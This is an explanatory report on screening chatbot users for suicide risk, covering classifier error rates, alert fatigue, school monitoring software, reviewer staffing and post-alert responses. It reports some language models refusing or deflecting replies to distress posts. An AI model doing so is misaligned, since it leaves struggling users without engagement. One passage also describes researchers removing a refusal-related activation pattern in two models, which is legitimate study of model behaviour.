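Many systems follow a sensitive first stage with a stricter second one, as Ash's safety classifier does. A case counts as found only if both stages flag it, so the two sensitivities multiply. The two false alarm rates also multiply if the errors are independent. In the table, which continues the invented example, the second check keeps 95% of the open cases that reach it and half of the hidden ones, whose signs are weaker.

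| System | Open cases found | Hidden cases found | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold only | 4,750 | 500 | 9,900 | 35% |
| Lower threshold only | 4,750 | 2,000 | 49,500 | 12% |
| Lower threshold, then a check that clears 90% of false alarms | 4,510 | 1,000 | 4,950 | 53% |
| Lower threshold, then a check that clears 50% of false alarms | 4,510 | 1,000 | 24,750 | 18% |

With a good second check, the system finds more people than the strict threshold does and raises half as many false alarms. But the second check discards half of the hidden cases that the lower threshold found, and it can't recover the 3,000 that the threshold missed. The system's sensitivity on hidden cases is therefore 40% × 50%, or 20%.

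The benefit also depends on how well the second check handles texts that the first wrongly flagged. A check with 99% specificity on ordinary conversations might clear only half of these, because a novelist's scene that misleads one model can easily mislead another. *Beyond the Classroom* explains that Gaggle's human moderators review what its AI filter flags before they alert a school, yet officials in Lawrence still dismissed most of the alerts they received.

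### Looking more than once

A system can also assess the same user repeatedly and act only when several observations agree. This works well if the errors are independent, which can be tested with the Ash audit. If each of the judge's four readings had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, only about 1 in 2,000 conversations without suicidal content would reach the December threshold of three flags.

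In the random sample, the judge flagged 5 of 594 conversations in at least three of its four readings. If its errors were independent, each reading would have to be wrong about 13% of the time to produce that many, and about 43% of all conversations would have received at least one flag. In the September batch, only 5.8% did. Five is a small number, but even at the low end of its margin of error, independent errors would have flagged about a third of all conversations at least once. Most of the judge's false alarms therefore seem to have come from particular conversations that misled it repeatedly, so a fifth reading by the same model would add little.

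Observations from different weeks are less alike because the user has written something new, but each week also gives the system another chance to be wrong. If errors were independent, a weekly false alarm rate of 1% would flag 41% of people who are never at risk at least once in a year. If errors were perfectly correlated, the same 1% of people would be flagged every week. Real users probably fall between these cases, with the novelist and the nurse flagged often and others flagged once by accident.

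Requiring flags in two different weeks would remove most of the accidental false alarms but few of those involving novelists and nurses. It would also delay any response to someone in immediate danger, and a user who hides suicidal thoughts well enough to avoid one flag is likely to avoid the second. Death within a week is so rare that if two independent flags each multiplied its odds by 80, as in the earlier table, the probability would still be only about 1%. If the second flag only doubled the odds, the probability would be about 0.03%.

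### Screening only people at higher risk

A higher base rate raises PPV without improving the detector. Spittal and colleagues show this for likelihood ratios between 6 and 10, the range they observed in existing models. For suicide within a year in the general population (assumed base rate 0.01%), PPV would be 0.06% to 0.10%. It would be 11% to 17% for suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm (base rate 2%), and 53% to 66% for repeated self-harm in the same patients (base rate 16%). A likelihood ratio of 50, far higher than they observed, would raise the PPV for suicide in these patients to 51%.

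Some of that improvement comes only from the higher base rate, since a random flag in the last group would be right 16% of the time. Detectors may also be less accurate within that group. If a model works mainly by recognising past suicide attempts, it will have little basis for distinguishing between people who have all made one.

Predictions over short periods remain poor even in very high-risk groups. Teismann and colleagues modelled suicide prediction for patients who had just left psychiatric hospital, using a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. They estimated 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year, 660 over a week and about 4,600 over a single day. The more accurate detector assumed in the table of targets would produce about 22 false alarms for each correct prediction over a week.

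A chatbot company usually doesn't know who has just left hospital. It could restrict screening to users who have mentioned suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, but most people who hide such thoughts would fall outside that group. Suppose the group contains 20,000 of the million users in the invented example, including 4,000 of the 5,000 open cases and 500 of the 5,000 hidden ones. If the strict detector were just as accurate within this group, its PPV would rise from 35% to 96%, but it would find 3,850 cases instead of 5,250, including 50 hidden cases instead of 500.

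## Human review and alert fatigue

A user can ignore a crisis banner triggered by a false alarm, but if a company promises human review, someone has to read every flagged conversation. A reviewer who has just dismissed 50 false alarms still has to read the next flagged conversation carefully. Doctors and nurses know this problem well, because hospital computer systems constantly warn them about drug interactions, allergies and other dangers.

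### Why people stop responding to alerts

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, most of them unneeded. One cause is the number of alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of hospital alerts, cites a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. This doesn't prove that the alerts caused the difference, since wards with more alerts are probably also busier.

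Alerts also lose their effect when few of them matter. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which 92% were clinically insignificant and only about four were useful. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, but even if it kept every useful alert, about two-thirds of the remaining 12 would be unneeded. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that overriding alerts can become a habit, and that clinicians then overlook the ones that could prevent harm.

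The third cause is interruption. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an interruptive alert that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide consultation. It appeared for any listed diagnosis such as depression, whatever the reason for admission, and gave the nurses no way to act on it.

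Clinicians in different health systems overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%, according to research by Phansalkar and colleagues cited in the review that describes the medical centre. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be justified. At the centre with 48 alerts per admission, a perfectly attentive doctor would have overridden 92% of them. To measure fatigue, researchers also need to know how many useful alerts clinicians override.

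Reviewers whose only job is to read a chatbot's flags still face large numbers of them, most of which may be false alarms. A school counsellor or a doctor with patients waiting has the same problems, and the alerts also interrupt their other work.

### A trial of interrupting alerts

Interruptions are annoying, but they get people's attention. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference interrupting makes at neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but not all of the clinics screened every patient for that risk.

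When a patient checked in, a statistical model from the team's earlier live test used the patient's diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic details to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or higher, the record system randomly assigned the visit to an interrupting or a passive alert. The interrupting alert opened a window on the clinician's screen. The passive alert only added the words "elevated suicide risk score" to a panel of patient information, and the same window opened if the clinician moved the cursor over them. With either alert, the clinician could choose to screen the patient with the Columbia scale or another assessment.

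Over six months, 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) reached the threshold. They involved 561 patients and 71 clinicians.

| | Interrupting alert | Passive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician chose to screen and documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The interrupting alert clearly worked better. The passive one may have had no effect, because a year earlier, with no alerts, clinicians had documented an assessment at 64 of 832 visits (8%) by patients with similar predicted risk. The counts of decisions to screen probably overstate how many patients clinicians assessed, since they record what the clinician selected in the alert window. Clinicians chose to screen 121 times after an interrupting alert, but in 58 of those cases the notes contained no assessment. Some clinicians may have asked and not written it down, while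 others may have clicked just to close the window.

The trial could not show whether the alerts prevented any harm. The hospital recorded no suicidal ideation, suicide attempts or psychiatric admissions in either group in the 30 days after the visits. Walsh and colleagues did not design the trial to detect a difference in attempts or deaths, and they call for a larger one that compares alerts with usual care.

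The model's average estimate was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients, but the hospital knew of none. Although the hospital would not have learned of every attempt, the gap is so large that the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics by a wide margin.

The trial also could not measure alert fatigue, because its 289 interrupting alerts averaged only about four per clinician over six months. A reviewer at a chatbot company might receive that many flags in 20 minutes. Even with so few alerts, clinicians chose not to screen at 58% of the visits where one appeared.

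### Monitoring what pupils write

Monitoring software in American schools is a closer parallel to chatbots, because it scans what young people type, sometimes including their conversations with chatbots. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, reports that about 1,500 school districts use Gaggle to monitor some 6 million students. Gaggle's reviewers check each flag before the company alerts a school. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* reports that 71% of the companies studied use AI to flag activity, but only 43% use human review teams.

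In one year, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At one arts school the share was about a quarter. Schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 alerts in the 2023–24 school year, 281 of them about suicide. The school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, received nearly 500 alerts over four years (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Associated Press). Most of the difference between Vancouver and Polk County must come from how each district sets up the software and what it counts, since students in Vancouver are surely not dozens of times more likely to be in danger.

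School officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed almost two-thirds of their Gaggle alerts. One student there said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". But officials say the technology has also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. As with the hospital alerts, staff have to read every alert to find the cases that matter.

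Some alerts lead to help. A counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that they receive three or four alerts a month and that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases. Often the family had not known. For *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), researchers at the American policy institute RAND interviewed school staff, health care providers and parents. According to a summary by K-12 Dive, some staff and providers described students at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would not have found. In another district near Seattle, a student who may have been a victim of trafficking used the monitored system to ask for help, knowing that a staff member would read the message.

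Other students react by hiding more. The Vancouver counsellor said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them, and a girl in Owasso stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop. In Durham, North Carolina, an alert about self-harm reportedly revealed a student's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family, and the school board later voted to stop using Gaggle. The alerts in Polk County led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. Without follow-up, we can't tell how many of these protected a student in danger and how many were frightening responses to false alarms.

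RAND researchers wrote in TIME that no study had checked whether the students that school software flags for suicide risk really were at risk, or how many at-risk students it had missed. They also found that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the police on weekends and holidays, when no staff are available to review them.

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* reports a more hopeful result for a rival product. In 65 counties that used Beacon throughout the study, youth suicide rates were 26.4% lower in 2021–22 than in 1,236 other counties, although the rates had been similar before the pandemic. The comparison is suggestive, but the paper says it doesn't support strong causal conclusions. The county rates cover all young people, including any whose schools didn't use Beacon, so the difference seems too large to be caused entirely by a program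 that monitors school accounts. Counties that pay for monitoring may also have spent more on counsellors or other help.

Staff shortages limit what any of these programs can do. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, told Bryan and Lurye that without enough counsellors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention". Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counsellor.

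### Missing what is rare

Even a well-rested reviewer may miss a larger share of cases when there are few to find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in laboratory experiments that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears. Professional searchers also miss rare targets more often.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this with 14 radiologists who read breast X-rays at a large hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old cases, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the X-rays showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, where the cancer rate was 50%.

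The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work, but only 12% of the same cancers in an experimental session where cancer was more common. Of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, seven were found by all six radiologists in the session, and the other eight were each found by at least one. The false alarm rate was 20% during normal work and 27% in the session, although that difference could be due to chance. The study could not completely isolate the effect of rarity, because the radiologists knew during the session that they were in an experiment. But one would expect them to be more careful with what they believed were real patients, and they missed more cancers during normal work.

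Airport security officers showed the same pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which officers searched five sets of X-rayed bags for weapons. Weapons were common only in the fourth set. The officers found weapons more reliably in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

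People seem to demand stronger evidence for something they rarely see, and to stop looking for it sooner. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces both correct detections and false alarms. This differs from alert fatigue, as even a rested, willing and uninterrupted reviewer can dismiss a faint sign because nearly every similar sign has meant nothing.

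These experiments used images, and the effect may not carry over to reading conversations. If it does, it weakens the case for a lower threshold. In the invented example from the discussion of false alarms, lowering the threshold increased the number of correctly flagged people from 5,250 to 6,750 but reduced the share of correct flags from 35% to 12%. If reviewers missed 12% of true cases at the strict threshold and 30% at the lower one, they would recognise 4,620 and 4,725 people respectively. The gain would shrink from 1,500 people to about 100. Reviewers would probably miss less than 30% in practice, because true cases would still make up 12% of flags, compared with 1% of cases in the X-ray study.

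The effect could also make audits undercount cases. The clinicians who read 600 random Ash conversations found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 1% of them, about as rare as cancer was in the radiologists' normal work. If the clinicians missed 30% of the visible cases, as the radiologists did, the sample contained eight or nine such cases instead of six.

Airports try to counter the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images, as *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* explains. A chatbot company could insert old conversations whose correct classification it already knows, which would also show how many cases each reviewer misses. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that this practice mainly improved detection of the kind of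 target the researchers had inserted. Inserting open statements of suicidal intent might therefore do little to help reviewers detect hidden intent, and companies have few verified examples of hidden intent to insert.

### How many reviewers a large chatbot would need

Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users and flags 0.15% of them, the share that OpenAI estimates show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It would flag 1.2 million users a week. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 100,000 hours and require 2,500 people working 40 hours a week. Each reviewer would read 480 conversations a week.

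This estimate is low, mainly because it includes no false alarms. If 0.15% of users were true cases, a detector as accurate as the Ash judge would flag about 7.9 million people, and reviewing them would take about 16,500 reviewers. Reviewers also need breaks. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of tools for content moderators, mentions a standard recommendation of 7.5 minutes' rest after every 50 minutes of review, which adds 15% to the hours. A company that promises fast review, as OpenAI does for its trusted contacts, also needs enough staff for its busiest hour rather than an average one.

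At a small service, reviewers providing round-the-clock cover would spend most of their shifts waiting. With 100,000 weekly users and the same flag rate, the service would have only 12.5 hours of review a week, but keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 168 hours, or more than four full-time staff.

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes Sona, a chatbot for psychological wellbeing that alerted a clinical team if a user reported any recent thoughts of death or self-harm on a questionnaire. In the second phase of the study, a language model also read every finished conversation and could raise an alert. The team then tried to contact the user.

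In that phase, 650 participants produced 284 alerts in about a month. At the same rate, a million users would produce about 437,000. The researchers had recruited people with at least mild depression or anxiety, so ordinary users would probably produce fewer. The team first tried to contact participants within about 12 minutes on average, and Glasner and colleagues judged the staffing adequate. Clinicians completed 71 risk assessments, of which 30 were negative and only one found that the person was thinking about suicide at that moment. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that their low threshold created a lot of work.

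The team worked around the clock from Monday to Friday. The company gave participants the questionnaire only during those hours, and just 1% of questionnaire alerts came at weekends. But users can talk to a chatbot at any time, and 16% of conversation alerts came when the team was off duty.

The work is also hard on reviewers. *AURA* (2024) studied people who handle harmful content for a living, including moderators and people who test AI models. Participants described exhaustion from viewing large amounts of it and greater vigilance in daily life, though nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. *HateBuffer* tested whether softening the wording of hate speech could protect moderators, and its interviews suggest that it may. The method would be risky for suicide review, because the exact wording is often the evidence. Neither study covered people who review suicidal conversations. They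 may find the work more distressing, or perhaps less so if they can see that it helps someone.

### Which flags go unread

A company that cannot hire thousands of reviewers has to leave some flags unread. The simplest way to do this is to raise the threshold for flagging, as the Ash team did when its psychologists could not keep up. People who hide suicidal thoughts give a classifier less evidence, so their scores tend to be low and are among the first to fall below the new threshold.

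Reviewing only the strongest flags can be sensible and still exclude nearly everyone who conceals intent. Suppose that a company's 1.2 million weekly flags consist of 300,000 strong ones, 60% of them correct, and 900,000 weak ones, 10% of them correct. If its 600 reviewers can read 288,000 flags a week, they would find about 173,000 true cases by reading only strong flags, compared with about 29,000 by reading only weak ones. But if they read only strong flags, nobody reviews the 90,000 true cases among the weak ones.

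A company that samples flags for review is likely to read all the strong ones first and sample only the weak ones. Choosing at random from all flags would treat everyone alike, but few companies would knowingly leave an open statement of suicidal intent unread in order to check a vague remark. A small sample of weak flags helps few people directly, but it is a cheap way to estimate how many correct flags fall below the threshold. Two or three reviewers could read 1,000 random weak flags a week, enough to estimate the share that are correct to within about two percentage points, provided the reviewers can recognise them.

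Automatic triage uses another model to decide which flags a human should review. On test conversations labelled by clinical experts, Sona's language model, Claude Opus 4.7, raised an alert for all 58 with current, active suicidal thoughts and for only 2 of 309 without any. The 309 did not include conversations with weaker warning signs, so the result doesn't show how the model handles the flags that are hardest to sort. Like the Ash judge, the model was not supposed to raise an alert based on earlier conversations alone.

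Another option is to use the user's own answer to decide which alerts are most urgent. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that responds to a possible risk by asking the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student confirms a severe issue, the chatbot assesses its severity, offers a crisis line and notifies school staff at once. If the student says no, a clinician reads the conversation within 24 hours to check whether it was a false alarm. This is safer than accepting the denial, and it lets staff respond first to students who confirm a risk. But a student who is at risk and denies it may wait up to a day for that review.

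## What happens after an alert

A chatbot company that acts on a flag can do anything from asking the user a question to sending the police. It can offer the milder responses to everybody, including people who conceal their intent. Stronger responses depend on singling out one person, so they rarely reach someone who has avoided a flag, and they do more harm to someone flagged by mistake.

### Asking and talking

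The least intrusive response is to ask about suicidal thoughts and keep talking. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* cites a meta-analysis of trials spanning nearly 50 years, which found that interventions that addressed suicide explicitly worked more consistently than those that avoided the subject. This supports talking openly about suicide, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can do it well.

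A chatbot that recognises suicidal thoughts can still reply badly. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models about 3,200 social media posts from three collections, one from the r/SuicideWatch forum. They varied whether they told the model that a post concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and whether they gave it a reply protocol that clinicians had helped write. GPT-5 nano checked each reply for refusal and 29 possible faults, such as ignoring what the person had said or giving wrong information.

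When the models had neither the label nor the protocol, between 18% and 64% of their replies to the forum posts had at least one fault, depending on the model. The most common fault was not paying attention to what the person had disclosed, and some replies refused to engage. Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused or deflected between 21% and 28% of the time, while most of the others almost never did.

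Labelling the posts was a little like giving the models a detector. With the labels, no model produced significantly fewer faulty replies on the forum posts, and four produced significantly more. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals fell from 13% of replies to 1%, but its faulty replies rose from 56% to 72%. Some models began recommending irrelevant or unreliable sources of help, or urging emergency measures that the post did not call for.

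The protocol gave the models instructions for acknowledging distress, checking on immediate safety and suggesting support, with different instructions for three levels of concern. Without labels, the protocol significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and collection. With labels added, only 2% to 3% of replies to the forum posts were faulty.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether preventing refusals would improve replies. In two models, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests and removed it. On forum posts chosen to include many that Llama had refused, refusals fell from 34% to almost zero, but faulty replies rose from 48% to 72%.

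The protocol may have improved scores partly because it includes some of the same things that the judge rewards. The test also used single posts, and nobody measured whether the replies helped anyone. But the protocol worked without a label, so a company could use it in every conversation. That makes it promising for people who conceal their intent, although the test can't show how well it would work for them because the posts openly disclosed distress.

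*Independent Clinical Evaluation* describes a different kind of failure, in which the chatbot gradually withdraws. In July 2025, 43 American therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with the model OLMo-2-32b. Each message introduced one new risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stressful event, until the client had mentioned seven. The participants marked whether each of the 829 replies acknowledged the danger, showed empathy, suggested help and invited the client to say more.

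The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek some kind of support. But only 14% of its replies invited the client to continue talking. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on, even though the model acknowledged risk more often as the risk factors accumulated. By the seventh message, an invitation was about one-sixth as likely as at the start.

Every message added a risk factor, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rising risk from the effect of a longer conversation. It also covered only one model, which the newest chatbots have far surpassed. Still, a user who has just revealed something difficult could easily feel rejected by a reply that names a helpline and closes the subject.

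A question about suicide is usually a minor interruption for someone flagged by mistake, although a grieving person might find it hurtful. It also gives someone who is concealing suicidal thoughts another chance to disclose them.

### Helpline details

Crisis lines put users in touch with a person without telling anyone else. The evidence that they help is encouraging but limited. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould et al., 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to American hotlines at the beginning and end of their calls. Their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain fell during the call. About 12% of those reached again later said, without being prompted, that the call had kept them from harming or killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, and people who choose to call may differ from people who see a banner in a chatbot.

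Users who are shown a crisis line number may not call it. In a 2019 trial on Koko, an online peer support platform, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested a way to increase use of crisis services. When a machine learning system identified a user in crisis, the platform gave either the usual referral or one that also addressed common reasons for not using these services, such as worries about what would happen on the call. Users who received the second version were 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service. The result relies on users who answered a follow-up question, but it suggests that a banner could help by addressing such worries as well as displaying a number.

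An unnecessary banner wastes a few seconds of most people's time, but people who see it too often may stop reading it. The banner itself puts some people off, like the participant in Knorr and Ammerman's study who answered less honestly because of bad experiences with crisis services. A company can also make crisis lines easy for everyone to find, so users can get the number without revealing anything. This reaches people who conceal suicidal thoughts, if they are willing to use the number.

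### Withholding dangerous information

A chatbot can refuse to give information that could help someone harm themselves without detecting suicidal intent, because the refusal depends on what the user asks. A person who gives a convincing false reason gets the same refusal as everyone else, so refusing may protect some people whom every detector would miss.

The evidence that a chatbot's refusal helps is indirect. *Suicide prevention strategies revisited* (Zalsman et al., 2016) found strong evidence that restricting physical access to lethal means reduces suicides. A chatbot can restrict only information, which a person may find elsewhere. A refusal could still delay someone during a brief crisis, and it keeps the chatbot from adding detail or encouragement.

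Refusing to answer after an alert denies information to nurses, toxicologists, novelists and worried parents who have good reasons to ask. A chatbot can limit this by refusing only the dangerous details and answering the rest. Goel and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot can firmly refuse to give instructions to a person in distress and still discuss how the person feels.

An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a 2026 bill, AB 1988, that defines a "crisis interruption pause". The chatbot would suspend its replies to interrupt the user's rumination and encourage them to seek human support. This might help someone caught in a harmful exchange, but the chatbot would also stop replying just after a person had disclosed a crisis.

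### Safety plans and follow-up

Services that do more than make a referral have the best evidence for preventing suicidal behaviour. One example is safety planning, in which a person and a clinician write a short list of the person's warning signs, ways to cope, people and services to contact, and steps to make their surroundings safer. Stanley, Brown and colleagues studied 1,640 patients at emergency departments for American veterans in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (2018). Staff at some hospitals made safety plans with suicidal patients and phoned them after they went home. Over six months, 3.0% of these patients had an episode of suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at hospitals that gave usual care. Patients were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

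*Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) examined detection separately from the care that comes after it. The study followed 1,376 patients at eight American emergency departments across three successive phases. In the first, the hospitals gave usual care. In the second, they screened every patient for suicide risk, which roughly doubled the share they identified as at risk. In the third, they added a further assessment, a safety plan that patients completed themselves, and phone calls over the following year.

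| Phase | Patients who attempted suicide within a year |
|---|---|
| Usual care | 23% |
| Universal screening | 22% |
| Screening, safety plan and phone calls | 18% |

Screening alone made no significant difference, which shows that staff can identify people at risk without changing what happens to them. The result doesn't show that finding more people is useless, because all of the patients in the comparison had recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. The phases ran one after another, so other changes over time could have affected the result.

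Follow-up can also be simple. *Effectiveness of brief intervention and contact for suicide attempters* (Fleischmann et al., 2008) reports a World Health Organization randomised trial in five countries of 1,867 people who had attempted suicide. Half received an hour of information and then nine short calls or visits over 18 months. In that time, 0.2% of them died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of those who received usual care. Later evidence is less impressive. Milner and colleagues (2015) pooled trials of letters, cards and phone calls and found fewer repeat episodes of self-harm per person, but no clear reduction in the number of people who harmed themselves again or died by suicide.

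A chatbot could help someone write a safety plan and check on them the next day, but these trials don't show that this would work as well. Goel and colleagues cite simulations in which models' coping suggestions lacked key elements of a safety plan. Human staff also looked after the patients in the trials, and hospitals had already identified those patients as at risk. Offering a plan or a call to someone flagged wrongly is mostly harmless if they can decline it. People who conceal suicidal thoughts can use a plan only if the chatbot offers one without requiring them to admit to those thoughts.

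### Telling a chosen contact

OpenAI began offering Trusted Contact in May 2026. An adult user names one other adult, who must accept within a week for the feature to become active. After an automated flag, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to reach out to them first. The trained reviewers described earlier then decide, ideally within an hour, whether to send a notice.

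The notice reveals only that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in. The sample notice also tells contacts that the system may have misunderstood and that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that a conversation goes to human review under the feature only after the user has received the warning. OpenAI describes the feature as optional support, not an emergency service.

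OpenAI bases the feature on evidence that social connection protects against suicide. That is a sound reason to try it, but a message from a company may not have the same effect as a close relationship. OpenAI has not published the number of notices sent, the error rate or the outcomes for users. A spokesperson told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026).

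NPR's reporters found the feature hard to find. A producer who opened a new account was not told about it, and when she asked in voice mode, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature did not work in voice mode, though OpenAI said it was working on this. When someone typing to ChatGPT seems to be struggling with suicidal thoughts, the chatbot may suggest setting up a contact, but the setup may be harder to complete by then.

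People who already talk about their suicidal thoughts seem likely to benefit most from naming a contact. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups for such people, told NPR that focus group members had wanted a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot's suggestion would persuade people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to name one. Many believe they are a burden to others, and naming a contact means asking somebody to worry about them.

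Someone who conceals suicidal thoughts must therefore be both enrolled in the feature and detected before a contact can be notified. Suppose 10% of users who speak openly have an active contact, but only 5% of users who conceal do. If the detector catches 95% of the first group and 20% of the second, as in an earlier example, at most 9.5% of those who speak openly and 1% of those who conceal would have their contact notified. Human reviewers would reduce both figures if they dismissed any correct flags.

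A false alarm could frighten the contact and embarrass the user, who may have to explain that the conversation was about a short story. After two mistaken notices, the contact may take a third less seriously. The user has at least chosen the contact and agreed to the arrangement, and the warning gives the user a chance to explain before the notice goes out.

### Telling a parent

Teenagers have less choice about who receives an alert. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes alerts for parents whose accounts are linked to their child's. The teenager has to accept or request the link, and ChatGPT tells the parent if the teenager later removes it. When the system detects possible self-harm, trained reviewers look at the case. If they see signs of acute distress, they contact the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out.

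OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be wrong and argues that it is better to let a parent step in than to stay silent. This is reasonable when a parent can help, and school counsellors have described alerts about children whose families knew nothing. But a parent may also be the reason for the distress. An alert about self-harm can also reveal something else, as the school alert in Durham did when it reportedly exposed a student's sexuality or gender identity. Even a correct alert can do damage if the parent reacts angrily, and the company can't reliably predict which parents will.

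Parental alerts do not cover teenagers who never link an account or who hide their distress from the chatbot. Many adolescents already stay silent because they fear a professional will tell their parents, so the prospect of an alert may also make some more guarded.

### Sending emergency services

In 2017, Facebook expanded a system that used machine learning to find posts and live videos suggesting suicidal thoughts, an early example of automated detection that could lead to a police visit. Facebook's reviewers could show the user sources of help or, if they saw imminent danger, contact local emergency services. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that the system had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide in the previous year.

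This figure is the number of people reached, and Facebook did not report how many of them were in danger, how many objected or what happened to them afterwards. Barnett and Torous (2019) criticised this lack of transparency and argued that the company was in effect practising public health, so it should meet the field's standards for testing and consent. Facebook did not offer the automated detection in the European Union, where data protection law is stricter.

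Natasha Singer of the New York Times examined police records for *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018). In one Ohio case, an officer located a woman after a call from Facebook, and she told him she was not suicidal. He did not believe her, told her she had to go to hospital either voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there for an evaluation. He had to decide without knowing whether she was hiding suicidal thoughts that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or telling the truth and losing her freedom to refuse because of a false alarm. A chatbot faces similar uncertainty when a user denies being suicidal.

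Crisis line counsellors try to avoid intervening without the caller's agreement. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) studied 491 calls to the American national lifeline from people whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. Counsellors and callers worked together to keep the caller safe on about three-quarters of the calls, and counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on about a quarter. A chatbot company that sees only text has less basis for choosing between these options, and it may not know where the user is.

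Police visits can save someone who is already in immediate danger, and no trial could ethically withhold them from such a person. There is little evidence on whether they help in less certain cases. The visits also carry a risk of violence. The Washington Post counted fatal shootings by American police from 2015 to 2024 and identified signs of mental illness in about one in five of the people killed. These deaths happened in many kinds of encounter, so the figure does not measure the risk of a welfare check. That risk is presumably small, but a company that sent police to thousands of people would have to take it into account.

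A visit may end in involuntary admission to a psychiatric hospital. The effect of admission is hard to measure because admitted patients are usually in more danger to begin with. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) addresses this problem by studying Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the doctor who evaluates a person depends largely on who is on duty, and some doctors admit more people than others. Among people whom some doctors would have admitted and others would not, admission nearly doubled the probability of dying by suicide or overdose within three months.

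That result comes from borderline cases, so it is weak evidence about people whom every doctor would admit. It also covers people evaluated as a danger to others as well as to themselves. Ross and colleagues (2024) used records of American veterans to estimate the effects of psychiatric hospitalization in general, and found more mixed results. They estimated that hospitalization lowered the risk of a later suicide attempt for about 28% of patients and raised it for about 24%. It helped most consistently when the patient had attempted suicide within the past day. Both studies suggest keeping forced admission for clear emergencies, but a chatbot's flags are mostly doubtful cases, especially when users hide their intent.

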